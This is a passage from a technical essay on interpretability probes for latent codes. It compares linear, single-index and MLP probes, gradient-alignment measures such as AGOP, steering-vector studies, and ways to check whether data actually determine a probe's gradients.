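An MLP can score arbitrarily close to 1 by using a steep ramp at x₁ = 2. The gap is then about 0.87, larger than any in the molecular study, although x₁ alone determines y. The linear probe finds the right direction but scores badly because no straight line fits a step well.

The gap also depends on how rare the property is. With the threshold at 0, half the codes have y = 1 and the best linear R² is 0.64. With the threshold at 3 on the same axis, it is about 0.015. Spiro and bridgehead atoms are rare, and the descriptors count them in whole numbers, so a threshold or a series of steps along one axis could produce low linear scores like theirs. An encoding in which the directions vary could also produce them, and the published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

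The way language models encode numbers is a real example of a bent scale. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, projected the internal vectors for numbers onto the direction in which they varied most. In five of six models, the numbers fell nearly in order along this direction, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.97, but the spacing shrank as the numbers grew. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found similar compression and noted that a logarithmic scale is nearly linear over short ranges. This may explain why some researchers using linear probes had concluded that the encoding was linear.

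The gap between a linear probe and an MLP probe can depend on the scale of the target, even when the codes stay the same. Suppose a projection stores log n exactly, for numbers spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000. The best linear probe for n has an R² of only about 0.62, but a linear probe for log n is perfect, so the gap disappears when the target is log n.

Conversely, the local directions can disagree even when the gap is small. Let y = z₁ + 0.1 sin(20z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The sine term has a variance of only 0.005, so a linear probe has an R² of 0.995 and the gap is at most 0.005. But the gradient is (1, 2cos(20z₂)), whose direction varies by up to 63 degrees on either side of the z₁ axis. The gap is small because R² depends on the size of the prediction errors, and the sine term has a small amplitude. Its slope is large because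 it oscillates rapidly.

A large gap between the two probes' performance shows that a weighted sum of the coordinates is not enough to predict the property, but it does not show whether the direction of increase changes across the latent space. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this kind of mismatch between a measurement and the claim it is meant to support as one of four common ways interpretability studies go wrong.

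### Adding a probe with one axis and a curve

To separate a bent scale from varying directions, one can fit a third probe between the other two:

f(z) = g(v·z),

where the probe learns both the direction v and a flexible curve g. This is the single-index form, whose gradients all lie along v. *Efficient Estimation in Single Index Models through Smoothing splines* (2016) describes a way to fit one, with a penalty that keeps g smooth. Fitting v and g together is much harder than fitting a curve along a known direction, because the best choice of each depends on the other.

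A cheap first attempt is to keep the linear probe's direction w and fit a curve to y against w·z. If the codes are Gaussian and y really equals g(v·z), the linear probe with the lowest expected error has weights

w = E[g′(v·z)] v,

where E denotes the average over codes. The linear probe then already points along v, however badly it predicts y. A variational autoencoder's training pushes its codes towards a Gaussian, so this shortcut is a reasonable starting point for the molecular model. In the threshold example it would raise the R² from 0.13 to nearly 1.

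The shortcut fails when the average slope of g is zero, as it is for z₁², because w is then also zero. One should therefore also fit v and g together from several random starting directions. Comparisons must use held-out scores, since a jagged enough g can fit almost any training set.

| Held-out scores | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All three probes score about the same | A weighted sum is enough for prediction |
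| The one-axis probe beats the linear probe and matches the MLP | One axis is enough, but the scale along it bends or reverses |
| The one-axis probe only matches the linear probe, and the MLP beats both | Prediction needs more than one axis |
| The one-axis probe beats the linear probe, and the MLP beats both | The scale is bent, and prediction needs more than one axis |

If one axis is enough, a plot of g shows whether the property rises all the way along it. If the MLP still does better, the search may have missed the best v, so more starting directions are worth trying before adding a second projection.

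Among the five descriptors with large gaps, drug-likeness probably needs more than one axis, because its formula combines several simpler properties nonlinearly. Even if the encoder stored each of those properties along its own straight axis, the directions would still change because of the formula, not the encoder. There is no similar reason to expect several axes for spiro and bridgehead atoms. Elabid and colleagues did not fit a one-axis probe, so we don't know whether a single curved scale could match the MLP on those two descriptors.

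## Testing whether the local directions share an axis

If an MLP probe depends on a single projection of the code, all its gradients lie along one line. One can test for this by computing the gradient at many held-out codes and measuring how much the directions differ. This takes several measures, because each can miss a kind of variation that another detects.

All of these tests depend on how the gradients are collected and scaled. For a yes-or-no property, it is better to collect gradients of the logit than of the probability. Codes with a zero gradient give no direction and should be counted separately. Rescaling the coordinates changes the angle between two gradients unless they lie on the same line, so it helps to give every coordinate the same variance first. Gradients can also disagree because of the probe's fit rather than the encoding, and this has to be checked separately.

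### Pairwise cosines and clusters

The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Cosines between random directions in 256 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√256, or about 0.06. An average cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, even though it corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees.

A low average cosine does not rule out a single direction that raises the prediction almost everywhere. Let u₁, …, u_n be the gradients scaled to length one, and ū their mean. Averaging the cosine over all pairs, including each gradient with itself, gives

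(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ·uⱼ = ‖ū‖².

The average cosine between a local direction and ū is ‖ū‖, the square root of the average pairwise cosine. If the average pairwise cosine is 0.1, the local directions have an average cosine of about 0.32 with their mean. Pairs of local directions are then only weakly aligned on average, but a small step along ū may still raise the prediction at nearly every code. To check, one can compute ū from some of the codes and count how often ū·∇f is positive at the others.

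The average cosine can also be zero when all the gradients lie along the same line. For f(z) = z₁², with z₁ distributed symmetrically around zero, half the gradients point in the positive z₁ direction and half in the negative, so the cosines cancel. Averaging the squared cosines avoids this, giving 1 whenever the gradients lie along the same line and about 1/d for random directions in d dimensions.

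Neither average shows whether the directions vary smoothly or fall into groups. Clustering the scaled gradients can reveal groups, but the k-means algorithm returns as many clusters as the user requests, even if the directions form no groups. It would divide the full circle of directions around the concentric layers into arbitrary sectors. For z₁², it would find two perfect clusters that are opposite ends of one axis. A histogram of the pairwise cosines helps because distinct groups usually produce separate peaks. If each group of directions also occupies its own region of the latent space, one axis per region may be enough.

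Even if the local directions agree perfectly at real codes, one axis may not be enough to predict the property, as the earlier example with two separate clusters of codes showed.

### Why the mean gradient can return the linear probe

Averaging an MLP probe's gradients gives a single direction, but if the codes are Gaussian, a linear fit would give the same one.

Let the codes have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and let p be their probability density. The gradient of a Gaussian density is ∇p(z) = −Σ⁻¹(z − μ)p(z). Integration by parts moves the gradient from f to p:

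E[∇f] = ∫ ∇f(z) p(z) dz = −∫ f(z) ∇p(z) dz = Σ⁻¹ E[(z − μ) f(z)] = Σ⁻¹ Cov(z, f).

This is Stein's lemma. It requires f to grow slowly enough that the boundary term vanishes, which a ReLU probe does because the Gaussian density falls off much faster than the probe can grow. The lemma also holds despite the kinks in a ReLU probe, since f is continuous.

Now fit a linear function w·z + b to f by least squares. The error is smallest when what remains, f − w·z − b, is uncorrelated with every coordinate of z. This means that Cov(z, f) = Σw, so

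w = Σ⁻¹ Cov(z, f) = E[∇f].

The vector w comes from a linear fit to the MLP's predictions, whereas an ordinary linear probe is fitted to the property y. The two fits give the same vector if the MLP's errors, y − f(z), are uncorrelated with the coordinates. This is true of the best possible predictor and should be nearly true of a well-trained one.

With Gaussian codes, the average of an MLP's gradients would match the linear probe however nonlinear the MLP was, so a match is not evidence that the MLP has learned the same axis. If the codes in the molecular study are close to Gaussian, for example, the average gradient for spiro atoms would show almost nothing about what made the MLP probe so much better than the linear one.

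The identity holds only for raw gradients, so scaling each gradient to length one before averaging can change the direction of the result. The identity can also fail when the codes are not Gaussian. For example, if f(z) = z₁³ + z₂ and the coordinates are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the mean gradient is (1, 1), but the least-squares direction is (0.6, 1), about 14 degrees away.

The mean gradient is still useful if there is one axis. When f(z) = g(v·z), the mean gradient is E[g′(v·z)]v, which lies along v whatever the distribution of the codes. Statisticians use this fact in average-derivative estimation to recover v without knowing g. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, cite a 1989 paper by Härdle and Stoker as an early source for such gradient methods. The estimate fails for z₁²,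 as does the shortcut of keeping the linear probe's direction.

### The average gradient outer product

The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, keeps the variation that cancels out of the mean. It is the matrix

M = E[∇f ∇fᵀ].

For any unit vector u, uᵀMu = E[(u·∇f)²], which is the mean squared slope of the prediction along u. Because the slopes are squared, opposite slopes cannot cancel. The leading eigenvector of M is the direction with the largest mean squared slope, and its eigenvalue is that mean squared slope. If all the gradients lie along one line, M has only one non-zero eigenvalue. In practice, the leading eigenvalue's share of the sum of all eigenvalues can be used to measure how close the gradients are to sharing a line.

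The AGOP is also the sum of a part from the mean gradient and a part from the variation around it:

M = E[∇f] E[∇f]ᵀ + Cov(∇f).

The leading eigenvector may agree with the linear probe only because the first term is large. The eigenvalues of Cov(∇f) measure the variation in the gradient that the linear probe leaves out.

The eigenvalues can also show when there are several axes. In sufficient dimension reduction, statisticians look for the smallest set of projections that keeps all the information the inputs contain about y. If the predictor depends only on k projections, every gradient lies in the k-dimensional space they span, so the AGOP has at most k non-zero eigenvalues. But a probe that predicts the average value of y will miss a projection that affects only how widely y varies around that average.

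The table shows how the measures differ on four functions of two independent standard normal coordinates, where e₁ is the direction (1, 0) and I is the identity matrix.

| Function | Gradient | Mean gradient | AGOP | Average cosine | Average squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁³ | (3z₁², 0) | 3e₁ | 27e₁e₁ᵀ | 1 | 1 |
| z₁² | (2z₁, 0) | 0 | 4e₁e₁ᵀ | 0 | 1 |
| z₁z₂ | (z₂, z₁) | 0 | I | 0 | ½ |
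| z₁² + z₂² | (2z₁, 2z₂) | 0 | 4I | 0 | ½ |

For z₁³, the mean gradient is 3e₁ because z₁² averages 1, and the AGOP is 27e₁e₁ᵀ because 9z₁⁴ averages 27. All the measures recover the axis, as does a linear probe, with an R² of 0.6.

For the other three functions, the mean gradient is zero, so by Stein's lemma the best linear probe is a constant with an R² of 0. The AGOP still finds the single axis of z₁². For z₁z₂ and z₁² + z₂², it shows that two axes matter equally. But every direction in the plane of those axes is then a leading eigenvector, so the one a computer returns depends on sampling noise.

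Neither the AGOP nor any other measure based only on gradient directions can distinguish the interaction z₁z₂ from the bowl z₁² + z₂², because both functions have gradients spread evenly around the circle. The functions differ in where each gradient occurs. The bowl's gradients point away from the centre, while those of z₁z₂ point outwards in some places and inwards in others.

Averaging the matrix ∇f zᵀ can capture this. For standard normal codes, this average equals the average matrix of second derivatives, by Stein's lemma. For the bowl it is 2I, so the prediction curves upwards in every direction. For z₁z₂ it has eigenvalues of 1 and −1, because the prediction curves upwards along (1, 1) and downwards along (1, −1). This measure can also miss curvature, since it is zero for z₁³.

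The leading eigenvector of the AGOP can also be a poor axis for prediction. The earlier function z₁ + 0.1 sin(20z₂) has gradient (1, 2cos(20z₂)), so its AGOP has eigenvalues of 1 along z₁ and 2 along z₂. The leading eigenvector is (0, 1) because the AGOP measures steepness and the sine term is steep, but z₂ accounts for only half a percent of the function's variance.

A candidate axis v therefore also needs the predictive test described earlier, which fits a curve to y against v·z. In the ripple example, the curve for the axis (0, 1) would have an R² of about 0.005.

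### Recursive Feature Machines

Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs) use the AGOP of a nonlinear predictor to find a global direction for a concept. In work on language models, the predictor is usually kernel ridge regression, which predicts a label from a code's similarity to the training codes. The algorithm fits the predictor, computes its AGOP, M, and multiplies every code by M^(1/2). This stretches the latent space along directions the prediction was sensitive to and shrinks it along the others. The algorithm repeats these steps a few times, then takes the leading eigenvector of the final AGOP as the concept vector.

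The sign of this vector is arbitrary. Reversing a gradient leaves ∇f∇fᵀ unchanged, and if v is an eigenvector, so is −v. Researchers usually choose the sign that makes v·z correlate positively with the labels, which works if the property rises along v overall. But if the property is z₁², the correlation is zero, so sampling noise determines the sign, and either choice is wrong for half the codes.

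RFMs have had mixed results against linear methods for detection. The developers of the concept-vector method tested detectors for harmful requests, toxic chats and untruthful answers on three language models, scoring them by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught. Using the best single layer, the RFM beat both linear and logistic regression in four of nine comparisons, tied with the better of them in one and lost to it in four. It lost on toxic chats in all three models, using only the leading eigenvector. Its four wins were all on the other two tasks, where it used the top two eigenvectors, so they are not clear evidence for a single axis.

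The developers reported that, of five kinds of steering directions, RFM directions were the best at making models rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. All five kinds were about equally good at making models switch between human languages.

In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison on 11 tasks. They added a direction to the internal vectors at every layer. The direction came from an RFM, a logistic regression or the difference between class means, and the strength of the edit was either fixed or a learned linear function of the current internal vector. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

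| Model | RFM, fixed | Logistic, fixed | Mean difference, fixed | RFM, varying | Logistic, varying | Mean difference, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 66.3 | 69.0 | 86.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4 | 76.3 | 74.6 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 74.3 | 75.9 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3 | 55.1 | 46.8 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 58.6 |

The RFM direction was never the best of the three at a fixed strength, but with a varying strength it was the best on three models and tied for best on the fourth. Letting the strength vary usually mattered more than the choice of direction. A varying strength can also be negative, so in principle one direction can work for an encoding that reverses along its axis.

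But with a learned strength, even a random direction can steer successfully. Random directions averaged 23% to 36% accuracy at a fixed strength and 47% to 72% when the strength could vary. On Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with a varying strength did better than the RFM direction with a fixed one. Successful steering with a learned strength is therefore weak evidence that the direction is the concept's axis.

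Hsu and colleagues also tested the RFM directions as detectors, using a single projection at each layer. Accuracy averaged over layers was 93% to 97%, compared with 66% to 68% for random Gaussian directions, so one projection is nearly enough to predict these concepts on the test prompts. But some of these tests are easy, since even random directions reached 87% to 95% at the best layer.

The amount of data may be a problem. Cheng and colleagues analysed a version of the RFM with a linear, multi-output predictor, assuming inputs with equal variance in every direction. With unlimited data, the first round finds the relevant subspace exactly, and later rounds only reweight the directions within it. With n samples in d dimensions, the error in the learned feature matrix is of order √(d/n) and does not accumulate over the rounds, even though every round reuses the same data. Hsu and colleagues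 fitted most of their directions to 200 prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose internal vectors have 4,096 coordinates, √(d/n) is about 4.5, so a bound of this kind would guarantee very little. For the molecular model, with 256 coordinates and about 635,000 training molecules, it is 0.02.

### Evidence that directions vary

Studies of language models have found that concept directions vary with context, but these studies mostly compare contrastive difference vectors instead of probe gradients. A difference vector is the model's internal vector for a text that expresses a concept minus its vector for a matching text that does not.

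Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, studied 20 concepts in three language models. For each concept, they combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors per layer. They called the average pairwise cosine of these vectors the alignment, and split it into an average within questions, γ, and an average across questions, λ. Since only 0.8% of the pairs share a question, the alignment is almost equal to λ. They then defined a concept's granularity as

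granularity = γ / alignment.

Suppose the alignment of two concepts is about 0.4. If γ is also 0.4, the vectors differ just as much when the question stays the same, and the granularity is 1. If γ is 0.8, the prompts give similar directions for each question, but the direction changes from one question to the next. The granularity is then about 2, a difference that the average cosine alone would not show.

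One could apply the same idea to probe gradients by comparing the cosines between them within and across groups of related codes, such as molecules with the same scaffold. High agreement within groups and low agreement across them would suggest that the direction depends on the context.

Concepts with higher granularity tended to be harder to steer. Robertson and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength for each concept's average difference vector. Granularity correlated at −0.46 with the best steering score they found. It also correlated with the number of trials needed to get within 5% of that score, at 0.44 in the paper's abstract and 0.37 in the main text, which uses a different correlation measure and a single model. The main text gives a p-value of 0.003 for the weaker correlation, but a correlation of that size across only 20 concepts would give about 0.11. The calculation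 probably pooled several models or repeated searches, which are not fully independent.

Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single steering vector often exists even when local directions vary, but that finding it takes a lot of searching. Limiting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment cut the average number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2, with almost no change in the best score. A useful steering vector is compatible with varying local directions because a global axis for editing does not require a global axis for prediction. However, they searched only along the average vectors, so a low score does not show that every other single direction would fail.

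In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) used a dataset about corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it. They clustered the internal vectors for the answers without this trait and computed a separate difference vector for each cluster. These vectors formed distinct groups far from the global difference vector, which suggests that the global vector is a compromise.

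Some of this variation could be an artefact of the clustering. Suppose the two vectors in each pair differ by a constant shift plus independent noise in each. Clustering the negative vectors groups them partly by their noise. This noise enters each cluster's difference vector with a minus sign, so the clusters appear to have different directions even though the shift is constant. Clustering the midpoints of the pairs would largely avoid this if the two vectors are equally noisy, because the sum and difference of their noise terms are then uncorrelated.

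Raval and colleagues also developed a steering method that adapts to the starting point. It maps internal vectors into a space that includes products of their coordinates, moves them along a straight line there, and maps them back, which gives a curved path in the original space. On Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for linear steering. For corrigibility, linear steering did slightly better on that model, with a gain of 21 points against 17, even though the corrigibility data were the main example of varying directions. On Phi-3.5-mini, the curved method raised corrigible answers by 93 points and linear steering by only 2. Results for open-ended traits such as rudeness were mixed.

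In *Surrogate Gradient Field for Latent Space Manipulation*, Li, Jin and Zhu (2021) directly tested whether an edit found at one code of an image generator works at another. They edited anime faces by moving each face's code along a curved path that adapted to its starting point, then added the total displacement from one face's edit to another face's code. A "mouth open" displacement worked about as well on the new face as a path computed for it. An "eyes closed" displacement closed the eyes but also changed the mouth in one example and made the face look unnatural in another. They showed this with a few images and did not measure how often it happened.

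The finding fits other work from the period. *Deep Curvilinear Editing* (Aoshima and Matsubara, 2022) cites a study by Khrulkov and colleagues in which the same attribute had different directions at different places in an image generator's latent space.

A probe's gradients can preview such a transfer test with little computation. If uᵢ is the local direction at one code, the probe's slope along it at another code zⱼ is uᵢ·∇f(zⱼ), which equals the cosine between the two gradients times the length of the gradient at zⱼ. But a positive slope means only that the probe's prediction would rise. In the "eyes closed" example, the intended change transferred, and the faults were in parts of the face that a probe for closed eyes would not measure.

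## Checking that the data determine the gradient

Differences between local directions are evidence about the encoding only if the data determine the probe's gradient, and accurate predictions do not guarantee this. The codes may never vary in some directions, so the probe's slope in those directions can be anything. Even in directions where the codes do vary, a probe can have tiny prediction errors and a badly wrong slope.

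### Directions in which the codes never vary

Suppose the encoder always outputs z₂ = 0. The probes z₁ and z₁ + 10z₂ then make identical predictions on all training and held-out data, but their gradients, (1, 0) and (1, 10), are 84 degrees apart. The copied coordinate in the earlier example causes the same problem, except that there the codes never vary along (1, −1).

Real codes may instead lie on or near a curved surface, the data manifold, which often has fewer dimensions than the latent space. At each point, tangent directions run along the manifold and normal directions are perpendicular to it. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that one can change a function's slopes in the normal directions almost arbitrarily without changing its values on the manifold. Near any point on the manifold, one can choose coordinates so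 that some of them are zero everywhere on it. Adding a multiple of one of these coordinates to the function changes its slope in a normal direction but not its values on the manifold. The proof then joins these local changes smoothly.

The simplest example from Anders and colleagues is a bank's loan classifier that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third input, tax, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. The extra term is always zero, so every decision stays the same. But the gradient becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender look irrelevant. They also retrained image classifiers so that the gradient maps showed the number 42, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percent.

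Someone chose these gradients on purpose, which is not how people normally fit probes. But ordinary training does not determine the normal slopes either.

### What training leaves in those directions

Each hidden unit k of a ReLU probe depends on the code z through w_k·z + b_k, so plain gradient descent changes w_k only by adding multiples of the training codes. If no training code has a component in some direction, the component of w_k in that direction keeps its random initial value. The probe's gradient is a weighted sum of the w_k of the active units, so its component in that direction also depends on the random initialization.

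Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated the size of the random part of the gradient for a network with one hidden layer, standard initial weights and fixed output weights. If the codes never vary in ℓ of the d dimensions and a fraction p of the units is active, the length of the random part is very likely between √(pℓ/2d) and √(2pℓ/d). With half the units active and half the directions unvaried, this range is 0.35 to 0.71, however much data there is. By comparison, the gradient of a linear function has length 1 if the coordinates are independent and both they and the function have variance 1.

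Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, multiplies the leftover components by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. Because the data don't affect these components, they eventually vanish, but with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01 they take about 69,000 steps to halve. Starting with smaller weights makes them smaller from the outset. When Melamed and colleagues did this, their networks became more robust to shifts away from the data and stayed almost exactly as robust to shifts along the data.

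These results are for plain gradient descent. The optimiser Adam rescales the update for each coordinate separately. This can change the leftover components, but not towards any value that the data support.

Removing the random part does not make the gradient correct. In the copied-coordinate example, the decoded property depends only on z₁, but a linear probe with slight weight decay has a gradient of about (½, ½), because this is the shortest gradient that fits the data.

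### Small errors with steep slopes

Few directions in real data have exactly zero variance, but the data may still only weakly determine the slope along a direction with low variance. If z₂ has a standard deviation of 0.01, predicting z₁ with z₁ + 10z₂ gives a mean squared error of only 0.01, although the gradient is 84 degrees away from that of z₁.

The slope can be wrong even in a direction with plenty of variance. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard normal variables, let the property equal z₁, and suppose the probe has learned

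f(z) = z₁ + 0.05 sin(100z₂).

The mean squared error is 0.05²/2 = 0.00125, so R² is almost 0.999. But the gradient is (1, 5cos(100z₂)), which can be as much as 79 degrees from the correct direction and is more than 74 degrees off at half the codes. In the earlier example with a sine term, a similar ripple was part of the property, but here it is entirely the probe's error.

The mean gradient is very close to (1, 0), because the cosine term averages to nearly zero. The AGOP averages ∇f∇fᵀ, which squares the errors in the slope, so they cannot cancel. It is about diag(1, 12.5), and its leading eigenvector is therefore (0, 1), a direction unrelated to the property.

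In general, a ripple a sin(kz) adds a²/2 to the mean squared error and a²k²/2 to the mean squared slope. Since k can be arbitrarily large, any nonzero mean squared error, however small, allows an arbitrarily large error in the slope. *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* (2026) similarly warns that training on squared error may not be enough when a later task needs accurate derivatives. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) proposes training on the correct derivatives as well as the outputs. This is rarely possible for a probe. For example, the number of atoms in a decoded molecule changes in jumps, so it has no useful derivative.

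The gradients of real networks can also change sharply while the output barely changes, even without a ripple as extreme as sin(100z₂). In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to 100 images so that a classifier's gradient map for each image resembled the map for an unrelated one. The median change in the output was about 0.001. They searched for these changes, so the result does not show how often gradients differ this much between ordinary inputs.

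Work on steering language models also suggests caution about the most sensitive directions. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) used second derivatives to find the directions in which a small change to a steering vector affects behaviour most erratically. These directions accounted for only 1% to 5% of the steering vectors' squared length. Steering along them moved behaviour the wrong way 53% to 100% of the time, depending on the condition.

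### Comparing retrained probes

A simple check is to train several probes with different random seeds, hidden-layer sizes and training data, then compare their gradients at the same held-out codes. If equally accurate probes have gradients that point in different directions at a code, the data and training procedure do not determine the direction there.

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) ran this kind of test on neural classifiers for tabular data. They compared gradients by the rank correlation of their components. As a baseline, they also compared the gradients of a single model at different inputs.

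| Dataset | Different inputs, same model | Same input, different seeds | Same input, one training example removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Seizures | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Warfarin doses | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Adult income | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The seizure models were about 98% accurate, but changing the seed altered the gradient at an input almost as much as moving to a different input in the same model. Someone who trained only one of these models could easily mistake the effects of the seed for directions that vary with the input. The baseline also matters for the Taiwanese credit data, where the correlation of 0.75 is less impressive because unrelated inputs already reach 0.35.

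For classifiers, matching accuracy is an especially weak guarantee of matching gradients. Black and colleagues prove that two classifiers can assign the same label to every input and still have completely different gradients everywhere except near the decision boundary, because the label depends only on the sign of the score. It is therefore better to compare probes whose logits also agree.

Resampling the data can make a probe's direction look more stable than it is. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tested each linear probe by drawing 32 training pairs with replacement from the original 32, refitting the probe, and repeating this 200 times. It called a direction stable if the refitted directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original. But each resample contains about 64% of the original pairs, so the directions would partly agree even if the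 pairs contained only noise. If the noise difference vectors are perpendicular to each other, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions nearly are, the expected cosine is about 0.71 for a probe that averages the differences and 0.80 for one that maximises the margin between the classes. Fitting probes to separate halves of the data avoids this problem, because the expected cosine for pure noise is then zero.

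Averaging the gradients of several probes reduces the effect of the random seed. Black and colleagues found that this averaging made gradients more consistent, and *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports a similar benefit from averaging a network's weights during training. If the random parts of M probes' gradients are independent, averaging divides their typical size by √M. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the probes share. If equally good probes have learned different solutions, the average gradient can point in a direction that none of them uses.

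Probes can agree perfectly on a gradient that the data do not determine. With enough weight decay, every probe will have a slope of zero in a direction where the codes never vary, although a slope of 10 would fit the data equally well.

Steering vectors have a similar problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compared vectors from two extraction methods for five traits in two language models. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the differences in measured behaviour were all below 0.27 standard deviations. They conclude that behaviour does not identify a unique vector, which also follows from the fact that some changes to an internal vector barely affect the output. However, the differences in behaviour could also be small because neither vector had much effect.

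### Projecting onto tangent directions

The data do not determine the normal part of a gradient, so Anders and colleagues suggest removing it. They find a code's nearest neighbours, fit a flat surface through them, and project the gradient onto that surface. If q₁, …, q_k are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the surface, the projected gradient is Σᵢ (qᵢ·∇f)qᵢ. In the first example, the projection turns both gradients, (1, 0) and (1, 10), into (1, 0).

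Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a gradient the projection keeps. They generated images of digits from 10 latent numbers, so they knew the tangent directions exactly. For a classifier with over 99% accuracy, the tangent part had on average 0.31 of the gradient's length. For a random vector in the 1,024-dimensional pixel space, the fraction would be about √(10/1024), or 0.1. The gradient was therefore clearly related to the data, but since 0.31² is about 0.1, roughly 90% of its squared length came from directions perpendicular to the manifold.

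The tangent share was no better than random before training, rose quickly in the first steps, and then fell as the classifier fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues also prove that good generalisation doesn't guarantee a high share. They construct a problem on which a classifier makes no test errors, but its gradient is tangent to the manifold at about half the inputs and perpendicular to it at the rest. A random tangent vector has a share of 1, so a high share doesn't show that a gradient is right.

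Projection requires an estimate of the tangent directions. To get one, we must choose the manifold's dimension and have neighbours close enough that the manifold between them is nearly flat. For one set of colour photographs, Anders and colleagues found the data too sparse and used an autoencoder instead, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. Projection also does not correct errors along the manifold, such as the ripple in z₂.

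A projection that keeps only the directions of greatest local variation can also erase real effects. If a rare feature such as a spiro atom hardly varies among a molecule's neighbours, the projection may discard the direction that encodes it.

Elabid and colleagues use something like a weaker form of projection. They compute the gradient after scaling every coordinate to the same variance, then convert the edited code back to the original units. The conversion multiplies the step in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation, so a coordinate that hardly varies barely moves. This does not help when z₁ and z₂ each vary but a combination of them, such as z₁ − z₂, stays constant.

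Recent work on language models has found useful information in the normal part. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, studied the J-lens, which averages a model's derivatives over many inputs to estimate which words an internal vector makes more likely. They proved that the normal part of this average can usually be changed freely without affecting the model's outputs on real data. They then showed this in Llama-3.2 3B with a small trained adapter. For a sentence about bananas, the adapter moved "banana" down to rank 83 in the lens's readout and put "toaster" first, but barely changed the model's next-word probabilities.

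But when they removed the normal part from the derivatives of unaltered models, the lens generally became much less accurate, probably because averaging over inputs made the tangent parts increasingly cancel in later layers. A local direction at a single code does not involve this average, so projection may do less harm there. Still, the result shows that the normal part of a derivative can carry useful information even though the outputs on the data do not determine it.

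Mackey and colleagues also compared ways of estimating tangent directions in a small network whose structure they knew. Estimates from nearest neighbours among the internal vectors were noisy, because some neighbours belonged to other branches of the manifold. Carrying tangent directions forward from the input with the network's derivatives worked almost perfectly.

### Smoothing the gradient

Smoothing replaces the gradient at a code with the average gradient at many nearby points. SmoothGrad, a common version, adds random noise to the input and averages the gradients, typically over 10 to 50 samples. Dombrowski and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less computation. They replace each ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βt)), which rounds off the kink, more so when β is smaller. For a single hidden unit, they prove that this replacement is equivalent to averaging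 over a particular kind of noise. Both methods made the gradient considerably harder to manipulate.

Smoothing removes most of the ripple's effect on the gradient. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation s multiplies the slope of sin(kz) by e^(−k²s²/2). With k = 100 and s = 0.03, the largest slope falls from 5 to about 0.06, and the gradient is never more than about 3 degrees off. But smoothing doesn't change the gradient of z₁ + 10z₂, because that gradient is the same everywhere.

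Smoothing assumes that the real slope changes over longer distances than the errors do. In the earlier example z₁ + 0.1 sin(20z₂), the ripple was real, but noise with s = 0.1 would remove 86% of the ripple's slope. Too much noise can erase all the local variation that made an MLP probe interesting. If the codes are Gaussian and the noise has the same covariance, the smoothed gradient at the average code equals the mean gradient, which points in the same direction as a linear fit to the probe.

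### Penalising steep slopes during training

Another option is to penalise steep slopes while training the probe, by minimising

E[(f(z) − y)²] + λE[‖∇f(z)‖²].

Suppose y = z₁, where z₁ has variance 1 and z₂ is always zero. For a linear probe with gradient (a, b) and penalty weight λ, the best values are a = 1/(1 + λ) and b = 0. The penalty applies equally to a and b, but only a helps the probe predict y, so the penalty drives b to zero.

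Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, prove that a gradient lies mostly along the manifold exactly when small random shifts off the manifold affect the output little compared with random shifts in general. They found that gradient penalties, training with noise and adversarial training all produce this robustness in image classifiers. Adversarial training uses inputs with small shifts chosen to cause the largest error, but keeps the original labels. In Bordt and colleagues' digit experiment, adversarial training raised the average tangent share from 0.31 to 0.68.

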